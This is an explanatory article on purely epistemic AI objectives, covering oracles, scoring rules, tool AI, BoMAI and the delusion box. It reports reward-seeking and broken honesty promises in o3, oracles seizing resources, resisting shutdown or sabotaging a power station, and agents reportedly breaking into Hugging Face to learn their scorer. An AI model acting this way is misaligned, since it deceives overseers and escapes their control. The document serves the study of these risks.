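# Risks and merits of purely epistemic objectives for advanced AI

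## What it means to give an AI a purely epistemic goal

A purely epistemic objective for an AI system depends only on how accurate or well informed the system is. A system with such an objective might be rewarded for forecasting the weather correctly or learning something new about chemistry, but not for curing a patient or pleasing the person who asked. Researchers have studied versions of the idea since the early 2010s. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organisation, is now working on a predictor called Scientist AI, and Elon Musk has presented a "maximally truth-seeking" AI as the aim of his company xAI. Part of the attraction is that maximising accuracy looks harmless, though it is disputed whether it would stay harmless in a system far more capable than people.

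This debate often involves two kinds of system, oracles and predictors. The 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box* describes an oracle as an AI that answers questions and does not act in the world in any other way. A predictor is a system that outputs probabilities, whether or not it pursues a goal. For example, a weather model is a predictor, though nobody thinks it has a goal.

Writers disagree about how much the word "oracle" implies. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) treat an oracle as an agent that can act only by giving answers, and they expect most oracles to have a motive for manipulating users through those answers. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) describe an oracle as something that makes forecasts without autonomously pursuing goals. A system that can only give answers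 could easily still have goals, so it is safer to use "oracle" to refer only to the limit on output.

### The score, the goal and the use

The phrase "giving an AI a goal" conflates the score developers use in training, the goal the trained system actually pursues, and the use people make of its answers. An objective can be epistemic at one of these levels but not at the others.

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting its parameters until its outputs score well on a set of examples. Many different systems would usually have scored equally well on those examples. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes the "base objective", which training optimises, from the learned system's own objective. Training might align the two objectives, or the system might merely learn what the base objective is, as a fact about the world, and score well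 to avoid being modified.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed a gap of this sort in working systems in *Goal Misgeneralization*. One system was an agent that had learned, in a simulated 3D world, to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert bot that already knew the order. Its reward was correct throughout, but it had learned to follow its partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot and received negative reward, even though it could observe the reward. In a second example, closer to question answering, the researchers showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions with two unknowns. When it was given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, its output was "What's 6?". Shah and colleagues use "goal" to mean only that a system's behaviour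 in some setting amounts to performing some task well. They do not assume a desire, or even an internal representation of the goal, and this modest sense is enough for most of the arguments about epistemic objectives.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence about systems that model their own grader. The study took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the automatic grader rewards. A late snapshot broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%, so the dependence on the grader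 had grown with training. Nobody had trained o3 on a purely epistemic score, and the figures can't be applied to a system trained that way. But the same difficulty would arise, because a system that aims at the truth and a system that aims at whatever its grader marks as true will give the same answers as long as the grader is right.

An accurate forecast of how a pathogen spreads would help both a health ministry and an attacker. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, leave misuse outside their safety argument and note that nothing in it prevents someone from building their predictor into an agent. Doing so takes very little work. Someone could ask the predictor which of a thousand actions would most probably bring about some result, then connect its answer to a program that carries out the top-ranked action. The combined system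 would pursue that result even if the predictor alone does not pursue any.

### Terminal goals, instrumental goals and two theses about them

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. For most agents, knowledge is largely instrumental. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) explains that decision theory measures the value of a piece of information as the difference between the expected value of an agent's best decision with the information and that of its best decision without it. Information that will never affect a decision is worth nothing on this measure. But the measure assumes that the agent doesn't value knowledge for its own sake, which is false of an agent with an epistemic terminal goal. Such an agent has no obvious point at which it knows enough, because no further purpose determines how much knowledge it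 needs.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final (terminal) goal. The argument depends on defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, because that skill can serve any end. There are minor exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is possible, and it does not imply that anyone knows how to install a chosen goal. It implies that a superintelligent system could value only true beliefs, and that intelligence alone would not lead such a system to value human welfare.

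According to the instrumental convergence thesis, certain intermediate goals help with so many terminal goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates include survival, better reasoning and more resources. If an agent's goal extends some way into the future, then in many situations it can do more to achieve that goal by surviving, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. Resources are useful for nearly any goal because sufficiently good technology can turn matter and energy into computers, backups or defences. Bostrom applies this to an AI that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi, and concludes that in many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate threats to itself. The example suggests that a goal is not safe just because it is intellectual. However, the survival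 argument depends on the goal extending into the future. A system whose objective is complete once it has answered the present question has much less reason to survive afterwards, though it may have a use for more computing power while it works on the answer.

Some doubt that the instrumental convergence thesis supports the fears based on it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for AI disempowering humanity needs a strong version of the thesis, and that neither the leading informal defence nor the mathematical theorems on power-seeking establish one. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least an element of truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. He doubts how much the claim predicts, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals, though he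 thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance at near-absolute power. If a system trained on an epistemic objective pursues what its designers scored, its final goal is known, and one can check directly whether control over anything would improve its score. The answer depends heavily on which epistemic objective it has.

### Four epistemic objectives

| Objective | What earns the score | Period it covers |
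|---|---|---|
| Per-question accuracy | The match between the present answer and the truth | One question |
| Long-run accuracy | The total of the scores of all future answers | Every step up to a horizon, which may be remote |
| Information gain | The expected change in the agent's beliefs about which hypothesis is true | Up to a horizon, or at one future date |
| Matching the Bayesian posterior | Closeness to the probabilities that a prior and a fixed dataset imply | No future period; the data are complete beforehand |

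Per-question accuracy and long-run accuracy can use the same scoring rule, but long-run accuracy adds up the scores across questions. Only a system that pursues long-run accuracy has a reason to give a poor answer today if doing so would lead to easier questions tomorrow. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* formalizes the long-run case with an agent that receives 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise, and that chooses its actions to maximize the total over a fixed number of future steps.

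Information gain is a different quantity, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines as the entropy of the agent's beliefs before an observation minus their entropy afterwards. Entropy measures uncertainty, so an agent split evenly between two hypotheses has one bit of it. If an observation moves the agent to 90% and 10%, about 0.47 bits remain, and the gain is about 0.53. The agent gains information only by learning about hypotheses, so surprise alone isn't enough. For example, an agent that already knows a coin is fair can't predict each flip, but it learns nothing from the result. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that when agents are built to maximise the entropy of their observations instead, noise distracts them from telling one environment from another. The choice of period matters here too. Ring and Orseau's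 knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate environments as it can by a single future date, so only what it knows on that date counts.

The Bayesian posterior is the set of probabilities obtained by updating a starting belief, the prior, on the data. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test comes out positive for 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who do not. Someone who tests positive then has about a 9% chance of having the disease. A system that matched this posterior perfectly would answer 9%, even about a person who was in fact ill. Accuracy in this sense means faithfulness to the evidence. Bengio and Richardson's group, who propose this objective, say that the posterior can be mistaken if the data are limited or the prior is bad. But a score based on matching the posterior does not depend on any future event, so nothing the system might bring about by answering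 could raise it.

### Scoring a forecast

Objectives that reward accuracy need a rule for scoring forecasts, and the obvious rule rewards exaggeration. Under that rule, a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to whatever then happened. Suppose she believes rain is 70% likely. If she says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she claims to be certain of rain, her expected score is 0.70.

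A strictly proper scoring rule removes the temptation to misreport beliefs. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as strictly proper if reporting her true beliefs gives a forecaster a higher expected score, calculated from those beliefs, than any other report. Two such rules are standard. Let pᵢ be the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred.

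- Logarithmic rule: the score is log pᵢ.
- Quadratic rule: the score is 2pᵢ − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²), where the bracket runs over all n possible outcomes.

The logarithmic rule is, with the sign reversed, the loss that developers use to train large language models, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out. Under this rule, a forecaster who calls an event impossible scores minus infinity if it happens, whereas the quadratic score never goes below −1. The quadratic rule is based on the work of the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, was the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest. Brier's own score is a penalty, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. For a yes-or-no event, the quadratic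 score above is 1 minus twice that penalty.

Suppose the quadratic rule is used to score forecasts of a yes-or-no event. A forecaster who knows nothing useful says 50%. Her squared probabilities add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so she scores 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 whether or not the event happens. A better-informed forecaster has good grounds for saying 90%. Her squared probabilities add up to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so she scores 1.8 − 0.82 = 0.98 if the event happens and 0.2 − 0.82 = −0.62 if it does not. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives an expected score of 0.82. If she exaggerated and claimed certainty, her expected score would fall to 0.80. The uninformed forecaster would not gain by copying the 90% either. If the event is really a coin toss, saying 90% would give her an average score of 0.18 instead of 0.5.

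A little algebra shows why. If the forecaster believes q and reports p, her expected score is

q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)².

The last term is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero only when p = q, which makes the rule strictly proper. The other two terms depend only on the belief, and their sum is smallest when the belief is 50%. A forecaster therefore maximizes her expected score by reporting her true belief, but an honest forecaster also does better when events are more certain. Better data could raise her expected score from 0.5 to 0.82, and so could making the event itself more likely. The usual theory sets that second possibility aside by assuming that forecasts do not influence outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues drop this assumption to study performative predictions, which change the probability of what they predict.

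### The case in favour

The chief merit of an epistemic objective is that nobody has to write down what people value. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say it appears impossible to state formally how right behaviour differs from wrong without enumerating every case, and they compare the attempt to drafting a law without loopholes. The quadratic rule, by contrast, can be written in one line. *AIXIjs* (2017) similarly argues that using information gain as the objective does away with arbitrary reward signals, and that knowledge is an objective quantity once someone has chosen a prior and a class of hypotheses. People must still make that choice and decide which questions to ask. Because the score leaves out human values, it also would not penalise a system for doing damage to become more accurate.

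Another advantage is that forecasts can be checked against events. Two public forecasting platforms already rank people this way, Metaculus with the logarithmic rule and Good Judgment Open with the Brier score. Over a few hundred questions, an overseer can see whether things given a 90% chance happen nine times in ten, without understanding how the forecaster arrived at that number. However, Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparing scores across different sets of questions takes considerable care, because some seasons and places are easier to forecast. Overseers also can't check forecasts about the distant future in time, or check claims about what would have happened had someone acted differently.

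Finally, accurate answers are useful. Waghmare and Ziegel list flood risk, epidemics and preventive medicine among the fields that now rely on probabilistic forecasts. Bengio and Cohen's group go further and argue that a system without goals of its own could generate hypotheses, design experiments and estimate the harm a proposed action would do, which would cover much of what people want from advanced AI. They hold that understanding is intrinsically safer than acting, which is plausible if nobody acts on the system's answers. But a health ministry pays for an epidemic forecast in order to act on it, and its actions change the epidemic.

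## The question-answering oracle and its reasons to seek data and computing power

One early proposal for keeping a very capable AI from doing harm was to build an oracle, an AI restricted to answering questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined this proposal in *Thinking inside the box*. They saw no strong reason why machine intelligence should stop at the human level, and they worried that a system well above it would have great power to steer the future by goals that might be flawed. Getting the goals right had proved considerably harder than expected. An oracle's goals could still be flawed, but they should do less damage if it can act only through text on a screen, which people can read before acting on it.

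Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom criticised various methods of controlling an oracle and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. A box limits an agent's actions but doesn't change its goals. In an earlier post, *Dreams of Friendliness*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the general worry that a superintelligence will look for ways to reach its goals that its designers didn't have in mind.

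Bostrom returned to oracles in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he warned against giving a question-answering AI the final goal of producing maximally accurate answers. Such an oracle would have the same reason as his pi-calculating AI to acquire resources, and also a reason to make sure people asked it easy questions. He suggested requiring the oracle to affect the world as little as possible, apart from the effects of its honest answers. He also suggested building several oracles with slightly different code and information and comparing their answers.

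*Superintelligence 15*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reproduces an argument that even a machine for answering questions has goals that could be wrong. Correct answers are a tiny fraction of everything a machine could print, so a machine that reliably prints them has to hit a narrow target. Saying "7:30" when someone asks the time seems to involve no goal only because the wish to answer is too ordinary to notice. But the argument doesn't show that the machine would act to make sure it kept hitting the target, since a pocket calculator also hits a narrow target and would do nothing to ensure that it continued to.

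### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar point at greater length in 2012. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* assessed a research organisation concerned with AI risk and complained, among other things, that it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings, and the program has no reason to trick her into following it.

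Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given an existing dataset. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. He thought a tool was quite different from an oracle as researchers then discussed it. He complained that the 2012 oracle paper assumed an oracle is an agent trapped in a box.

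Some people had told Karnofsky that a tool would need to collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is already a kind of action. He replied that a tool takes its dataset as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can display that fact and a proposal for collecting more, and people can decide whether to accept it. He allowed that people might skip some of these reviews once a type of proposal had proved reliable. Which reviews they drop matters a lot, because each one dropped would make the tool more like an agent.

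Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, objected that a tool AI sounds safe only while it is described in English. A programmer has to turn "display the plan in a user-friendly way" into a computation. Yudkowsky's version models the user and the universe, predicts how accurate the user's beliefs would be after each possible explanation, and chooses an explanation on that basis. The display step is then a search over possible messages for their effects on a person. Its objective is also epistemic, but it concerns the accuracy of the user's beliefs rather than the machine's.

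Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine reports that the patient will certainly die soon, having predicted that this report will lead him to kill himself. His suicide makes the report accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky argued that scoring the plan only by how good its outcome seems to the user doesn't help, because the machine might then say something false that leads the user to the outcome it ranks highest.

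Yudkowsky also doubted that a powerful tool could be a simple loop that scores every possible action, because there are far too many actions to score. Researchers needed 15 years to prove that some position of the Rubik's Cube takes at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They did this by developing new mathematics and writing new code. A tool that did better would also have to do original research, which means choosing what to compute in pursuit of some goal. Human reviewers might miss most problems with the tool's proposals. If it proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could confirm unaided that the protein would fold as predicted.

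The two also disagreed about what developers would build. Karnofsky expected tools to be the default, since practically all software could run in that mode. Yudkowsky pointed to cars that adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs that place orders within microseconds. Yudkowsky has turned out to be closer to the truth, as developers now routinely build language models into agents that run code and use the web without asking about each step. Karnofsky's idea of a fixed dataset is still useful, because a program that takes its data as fixed and doesn't choose its outputs for their effects has nothing to gain from a larger computer, though calling a program a tool doesn't guarantee that it works this way.

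### What a sensor is worth to an oracle

Suppose the oracle is an agent whose terminal goal is long-run accuracy. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for someone who updates by Bayes' rule, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it if the information might change the decision for the better. An oracle decides which probability to report. Suppose it can check a sensor before it answers.

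1. The oracle could ignore the reading and report what it would have reported anyway. Its expected score would then be the same as without the sensor.
2. So the best policy with the sensor scores at least as well as the best policy without it.
3. If some possible reading would change the oracle's belief, a strictly proper scoring rule gives the new belief a higher expected score, in light of that reading, than the old one. The sensor then has a positive value.

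In symbols, let S(p) be the score for reporting p, let x be the reading, and let E stand for an expected value. Then

E[ maxₚ E[S(p) | x] ] ≥ maxₚ E[S(p)].

The left side is the expected score of an oracle that looks before choosing its report, and the right side is the expected score of one that has to choose without looking.

Suppose the oracle is scored by the quadratic rule and faces a series of yes-or-no questions about which it knows nothing useful. Without the sensor, it says 50% each time and scores 0.5. The sensor's reading points to the right answer nine times in ten, so it moves the oracle to 90% half the time and to 10% the other half. The expected score is 0.82 in both cases, so the sensor adds an expected 0.32 points a question, or 320 points over 1,000 questions. More generally, a reading raises the expected score under this rule by twice the average squared change in belief,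 which here is 2 × 0.4². Under the logarithmic rule, with scores in bits, the sensor adds about 0.53 a question, which equals the information it is expected to provide about the answer.

If an unanswered question scores zero, the oracle would have reason to obtain the sensor even if that meant leaving the first 390 questions unanswered, because 610 × 0.82 is slightly more than 500. Real sensors also require money, land and materials, which Good's theorem leaves out. The oracle considers these only if using them lowers its score, so it would give no weight to somebody's house on the best site for the sensor.

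The gains shrink because the quadratic score can't exceed 1. A better sensor that took the oracle from 90% to 99% would add about 0.16 points per question, while one that took it from 99% to 99.9% would add only about 0.018. But 0.018 points on each of a million questions is 18,000 points, and the oracle stops only when a further improvement would lose it more points than it gains.

### Computing power, survival and a simpler world

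More computing power helps an oracle much as a sensor does. The ideal reasoner in Good's theorem immediately works out everything its data imply, but a real machine doesn't. It might hold the full sequence of a protein and still be unable to predict whether a drug will bind to it, because the calculation takes too long. Faster hardware could raise its confidence in an answer from 50% to 90% without any new observation, for the same gain of 0.32 points.

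*Oracle AI*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, describes an extreme case. An oracle might work out that it could answer a question more accurately if it turned all the matter outside its box into computing hardware, which would kill everything alive. This scenario requires an oracle with extraordinary abilities and a question whose answer still improves with that much extra computing. A much less capable oracle, working on a less demanding question, could still have a reason to acquire a second data centre.

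An oracle that has been shut down scores nothing on later questions. If it expects a positive score on each of them, it can raise its expected total by preventing a shutdown. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. To misbehave, the AI must first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong thought this would be only a slight extra difficulty for a superintelligent system, and he proposed making the AI indifferent to its own destruction.

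An oracle's incentive to survive also depends on whether its scores are positive or negative. An honest forecaster expects at least 0.5 on every yes-or-no question under the quadratic rule, so it expects to gain points from each additional question. But logarithmic scores are never above zero. If unasked questions count as zero, an oracle that maximizes its total logarithmic score does best when nobody asks it anything, and it might favor being shut down. Adding a constant to every score could reverse this without changing the incentive to be honest. A designer could try to choose a constant that makes the oracle roughly indifferent to being asked questions, but a constant that works for hard questions would give it a reason to seek easy ones.

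Finally, the oracle could make the world easier to predict. Sensors and computers only help it discover what there is to know, so they wouldn't help it predict how a fair coin will land. But if it could weight the coin heavily enough, it would score nearly 1. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists this among the problems with oracles, since simplifying or controlling part of the world can make questions about it easier to answer.

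Suppose people ask every morning whether a certain power station will fail that day. An oracle that wrecked the station beyond repair on Monday could answer with near certainty from Tuesday onwards. It would score just as well if it kept the station running perfectly, but wrecking things is usually easier. Some formal models include an even easier method, the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations.

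Of these incentives, the one to control the world seems hardest to satisfy. Once an oracle has learned everything it can about the power station, it has no reason to buy more sensors, but it can still gain by controlling events to remove the remaining uncertainty.

### When the argument fails

The argument so far depends on the oracle adding up its scores over time, having a model of its own future and being able to take actions that reach the outside world. Many useful systems don't fit this description. A conventional weather model, for example, calculates tomorrow's pressure from today's and has no model of itself making forecasts next week. A sensor is worth 320 points only to a system that can compare futures with and without the sensor and chooses its outputs accordingly.

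Limiting the system's actions also helps, but an oracle must still be able to give answers, and these can influence the people who read them. For example, an oracle might say that it could answer a question better with more hardware. It may well be right, and the reader may be able to buy the hardware.

The argument depends most on the assumption that the oracle pursues long-run accuracy. Suppose it instead pursues accuracy on each question separately, its answer is due in an hour, and a faster computer could arrive tomorrow. The computer can't improve that answer, so the oracle has no reason to order it. The oracle also loses nothing if someone switches it off after it answers, and it has no reason to make tomorrow's questions easier.

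Rewarding the oracle for accuracy on each question separately doesn't remove every incentive to gain resources or influence, however. If the oracle has a year to work on an answer, a computer that arrives tomorrow would help it a great deal, so someone also has to set a short deadline. Some questions also take a long time to resolve. If someone asks whether a power station will fail next March, the answer's score depends on what happens in March, and an oracle with any influence over the station can improve its score by using that influence. Even if developers score every answer separately, the trained system may still pursue a longer-term goal, because a system's goal can differ from the score used to train it.

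Nobody has tested the argument on a very capable oracle, but a recent incident gives some indirect evidence. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed motivated mainly by learning how the automated scorer worked, and less by stealing answer keys.

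The incident suggests that present-day systems will sometimes go well outside their assigned task to get information that might raise their score. It doesn't show that a system with accuracy as its terminal goal would do the same, because these agents were seeking a passing score and knowledge of the scorer was useful to them only as a means to it. An oracle that pursued long-run accuracy would have a similar reason to seek information about whatever affected its score, but the incident can't establish how strong that reason would be or whether training would produce such an oracle. METR also cautions that its investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and that its data missed a small part of the activity.

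### A boxed agent with a short horizon

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, developed the per-question reply into a formal design with a proof. They call the design BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode is a fixed number of these exchanges, and the agent chooses its actions to maximise its reward in the current episode only. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives zero reward for the remaining steps.

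The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, and only after the operator has left, when all the rewards for the episode are final. Even a successful plan to seize a data centre would therefore not increase the agent's reward.

Cohen and colleagues noticed a gap in this reasoning. The agent has to learn from experience whether its reward is the number the operator types or the number the computer stores in memory. Both hypotheses fit its experience equally well, because the two numbers are the same as long as nobody tampers with the memory. But an agent that believed its reward was the stored number might trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later change that number.

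To deal with this, they make the agent sceptical of hypotheses that need a lot of memory. A hypothesis on which outside tampering pays off has to model how the outside world responds to the agent's actions to predict the episode's rewards, which should take more memory than modelling the room alone. Each additional cell of memory that a hypothesis needs during an episode multiplies its starting probability by β, a number less than 1. If β is 0.01, a hypothesis that needs three more cells starts out a million times less probable, other things being equal. Memory is unlimited between episodes, so the agent can still represent what happened outside while the door was open.

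According to the theorem, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will eventually settle permanently on hypotheses that give it no reason to influence the outside world.

BoMAI also uses information gain, but only to decide when a human mentor should choose its actions. At the start of each episode, the agent calculates how much it would expect to learn if the mentor took over. The more it expects to learn, the more likely the mentor is to take over. Since the agent starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the mentor's episodes become rare. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least about as much reward as the mentor would.

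These results assume that no information can leave the room while the door is shut and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The claim about memory is also an assumption. Cohen and colleagues support it with a leaderboard of reinforcement learning programs, where the better programs used more memory in larger environments, but this is far from showing that the claim holds for a model of the whole world. The true environment must also be among the hypotheses that the agent considers, which means BoMAI needs far too much computation to run.

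The guarantee holds only in the limit, so it doesn't rule out dangerous behaviour early on. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum post about the work, Cohen suspects that the agent would be unambitious for its entire lifetime, but this is not proved. The informal argument is that the agent would quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

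BoMAI's objective isn't epistemic, because the operator rewards whatever convinces her. A correct answer has an advantage only to the extent that she can recognise it. Cohen and colleagues think such deception is tolerable in an agent with no outside ambitions, since people can find the mistake and try again. For example, a better-informed team could enter the room and ask the agent for the best argument against its own proposal. They worry more about blackmail. The agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless it got a high reward, though the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

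An accuracy score could replace the operator's judgement if someone could calculate it before the door opened. This would work for mathematical proofs that a program in the room can check, or for questions whose answers the operator brought with her, but not for a forecast of next year's epidemic. Scoring that forecast means waiting for events outside the room, and an agent that cared about its score would again have a reason to influence them. Counterfactual oracles, which earn a score only for answers that nobody reads, are one attempt to avoid this problem.

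## Prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents in a formal model

An agent that forecasts failures at a power station could improve its score without controlling the station, by replacing the feed from the station's instruments with a recording of a normal day.

In 2011 Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would tamper in this way. They compared four agents, two of which have purely epistemic goals but behave in almost opposite ways. The prediction-seeker tries to predict its own observations, and the knowledge-seeker tries to find out which environment it is in.

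### The idealised agent

All four agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent. On each turn, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns an observation. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. The agent doesn't know which environment it faces, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives each one a starting weight. In AIXI, the weight halves with each extra bit of program length, so simpler environments start out more probable. Each observation rules out every program that would have produced a different one. The weight of a history h, written ρ(h), is the total starting weight of all programs consistent with it.

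What the agent pursues depends on its utility function, which gives each history a number, and its horizon function, which sets how much the utility at each future step counts. To choose an action, the agent considers every observation that might follow, the best action it could take next, and so on into the future. The value of taking action a after history h is

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) × [ w(t, k) × u(hao) + maxₐ′ v(haoa′) ].

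Here o is a possible observation, ρ(o | ha) is its probability, u is the utility, and w(t, k) is the weight an agent at step t gives to the later step k. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

No real computer could carry out this calculation. Ring and Orseau use it anyway because only an agent that performs it is guaranteed to find the best strategy for its goal, and such an agent is a useful guide to the limits of agents people could build.

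The prediction-seeker is the long-run accuracy agent described earlier, which receives a utility of 1 for each correct prediction. It always guesses the observation it considers most probable. The knowledge-seeker's utility is −ρ(h). As observations rule out programs, ρ(h) shrinks and the utility rises towards zero. The knowledge-seeker's horizon function counts only a single future step, so how quickly it learns before then doesn't matter.

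Suppose the environment contains three covered coins, each equally likely to show heads or tails, and the agent can uncover one per step. The eight possible arrangements each have a weight of 1/8. The knowledge-seeker starts with a utility of −1, which rises to −1/2 after it uncovers one coin, −1/4 after two and −1/8 after all three. The prediction-seeker has to guess each coin before seeing it, so its expected score is 1.5 out of 3.

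### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau then place a delusion box between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. Every observation passes through the box on its way to the agent. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action in the inner environment and a program for the box to run. The box starts with a program that passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other program.

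The box stands for any way an agent might find to control its own inputs, such as rewiring a sensor. Ring and Orseau think an intelligent agent would probably find one, since a real-world agent is likely to have a lot of control over its immediate surroundings.

An agent that seeks reward would use the box to report the maximum reward at every step. John Aslanides simulated something similar in his master's thesis, *AIXIjs*. A reward-seeking agent was searching a maze for a tile that gave rewards, and another tile let it modify itself so that everything it perceived was maximally rewarding. As soon as that second tile came within the six steps the agent could plan ahead, it gave up its search, went straight there, and did nothing useful afterwards.

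The prediction-seeker isn't after reward, but Ring and Orseau argue that it would use the box too:

1. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the weight that remains. The number of mistakes an agent makes before it identifies its world is therefore roughly −log₂ of that world's starting weight.
2. Many possible worlds contain a delusion box, and their combined weight is larger than the weight of the one true world. The agent therefore needs fewer mistakes to become convinced that it has a box than to learn everything else about its world.
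3. Once worlds with a box make up more than half of its remaining belief, the agent programs the box to produce something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros. It then stops making mistakes.

As a numerical example of the second step, suppose the true world has a starting weight of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, while the worlds with a box have a combined weight of 1 in 2²⁰. The agent would be convinced that the box exists after about 20 mistakes, but it would need about 1,000 to work out the rest. In the coin example, if every arrangement came with a box, the agent could set the box to show heads each time and score 3 instead of 1.5 without ever finding out how the coins lay.

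The threshold of one half is rough. At that point the box's programmed output becomes the most probable next observation, but using the box may not be the best choice yet. Ring and Orseau give a more careful threshold for the reward-seeking agent. They show that it will use the box at the latest when the probability of having one exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is its average reward without the box. For a predictor that is already right 80% of the time, the same calculation gives about 83%. This higher threshold would delay the switch but not prevent it, because the agent is assumed to have explored enough to become as confident as it needs to be that it has a box.

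A shorter horizon doesn't help here, because the box changes the next observation. An agent that cared only about its next prediction would still use it. Scoring each answer separately protects against long-term schemes, but only if the agent can't interfere with the observation used to score its current answer.

Despite the box's name, the prediction-seeker need not believe anything false. It knows that the zeros come from its own program and predicts its inputs perfectly, but it is ignorant of everything behind the box. A designer who chose this objective to get an agent with accurate beliefs about the world would have rewarded accurate predictions of a data stream instead.

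The knowledge-seeker gains nothing from this trick. Every world with a box would produce the same row of zeros, so seeing them can't rule out any of those worlds, and ρ(h) can't fall below their combined weight. In the coin example, the agent would stay at −1 while it watched the box but could reach −1/8 by looking at the coins. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal knowledge-seeker "will not consistently use the delusion box". This wording allows occasional use, and a first try might well be informative because it would show whether the box works.

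They call these results "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, though they give proofs where they can. The difference between an argument and a proof matters most for the knowledge-seeker, because their argument covers an agent that already knows the true environment when it plans, although its utility still depends on the original weights. They expect a knowledge-seeker that has to learn about its environment to end up behaving the same way, but they don't prove it.

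### When the agent's code can change

In the model so far, nothing could change the agent itself. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's code inside the inner environment, where both the agent and the environment can rewrite it. A separate, infinitely fast machine runs whatever code is there. An agent can now die, in the sense that a change to its code may stop it from pursuing its original utility.

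The survival agent, included for comparison, receives 1 for every step on which its code is unchanged. It can become very cautious. If an action once caused the environment to delete the agent's code for a step, the agent may never try that action again, even if it has since become harmless.

They then consider a simple case in which the prediction-seeker either keeps its code or becomes a "simpleton" that lets observations through the box unaltered. With its original code, it can feed itself zeros and predict every one. As a simpleton, it receives observations from a complicated world and makes many mistakes for a long time. Its total therefore depends almost entirely on keeping its code intact, so it behaves much like the survival agent.

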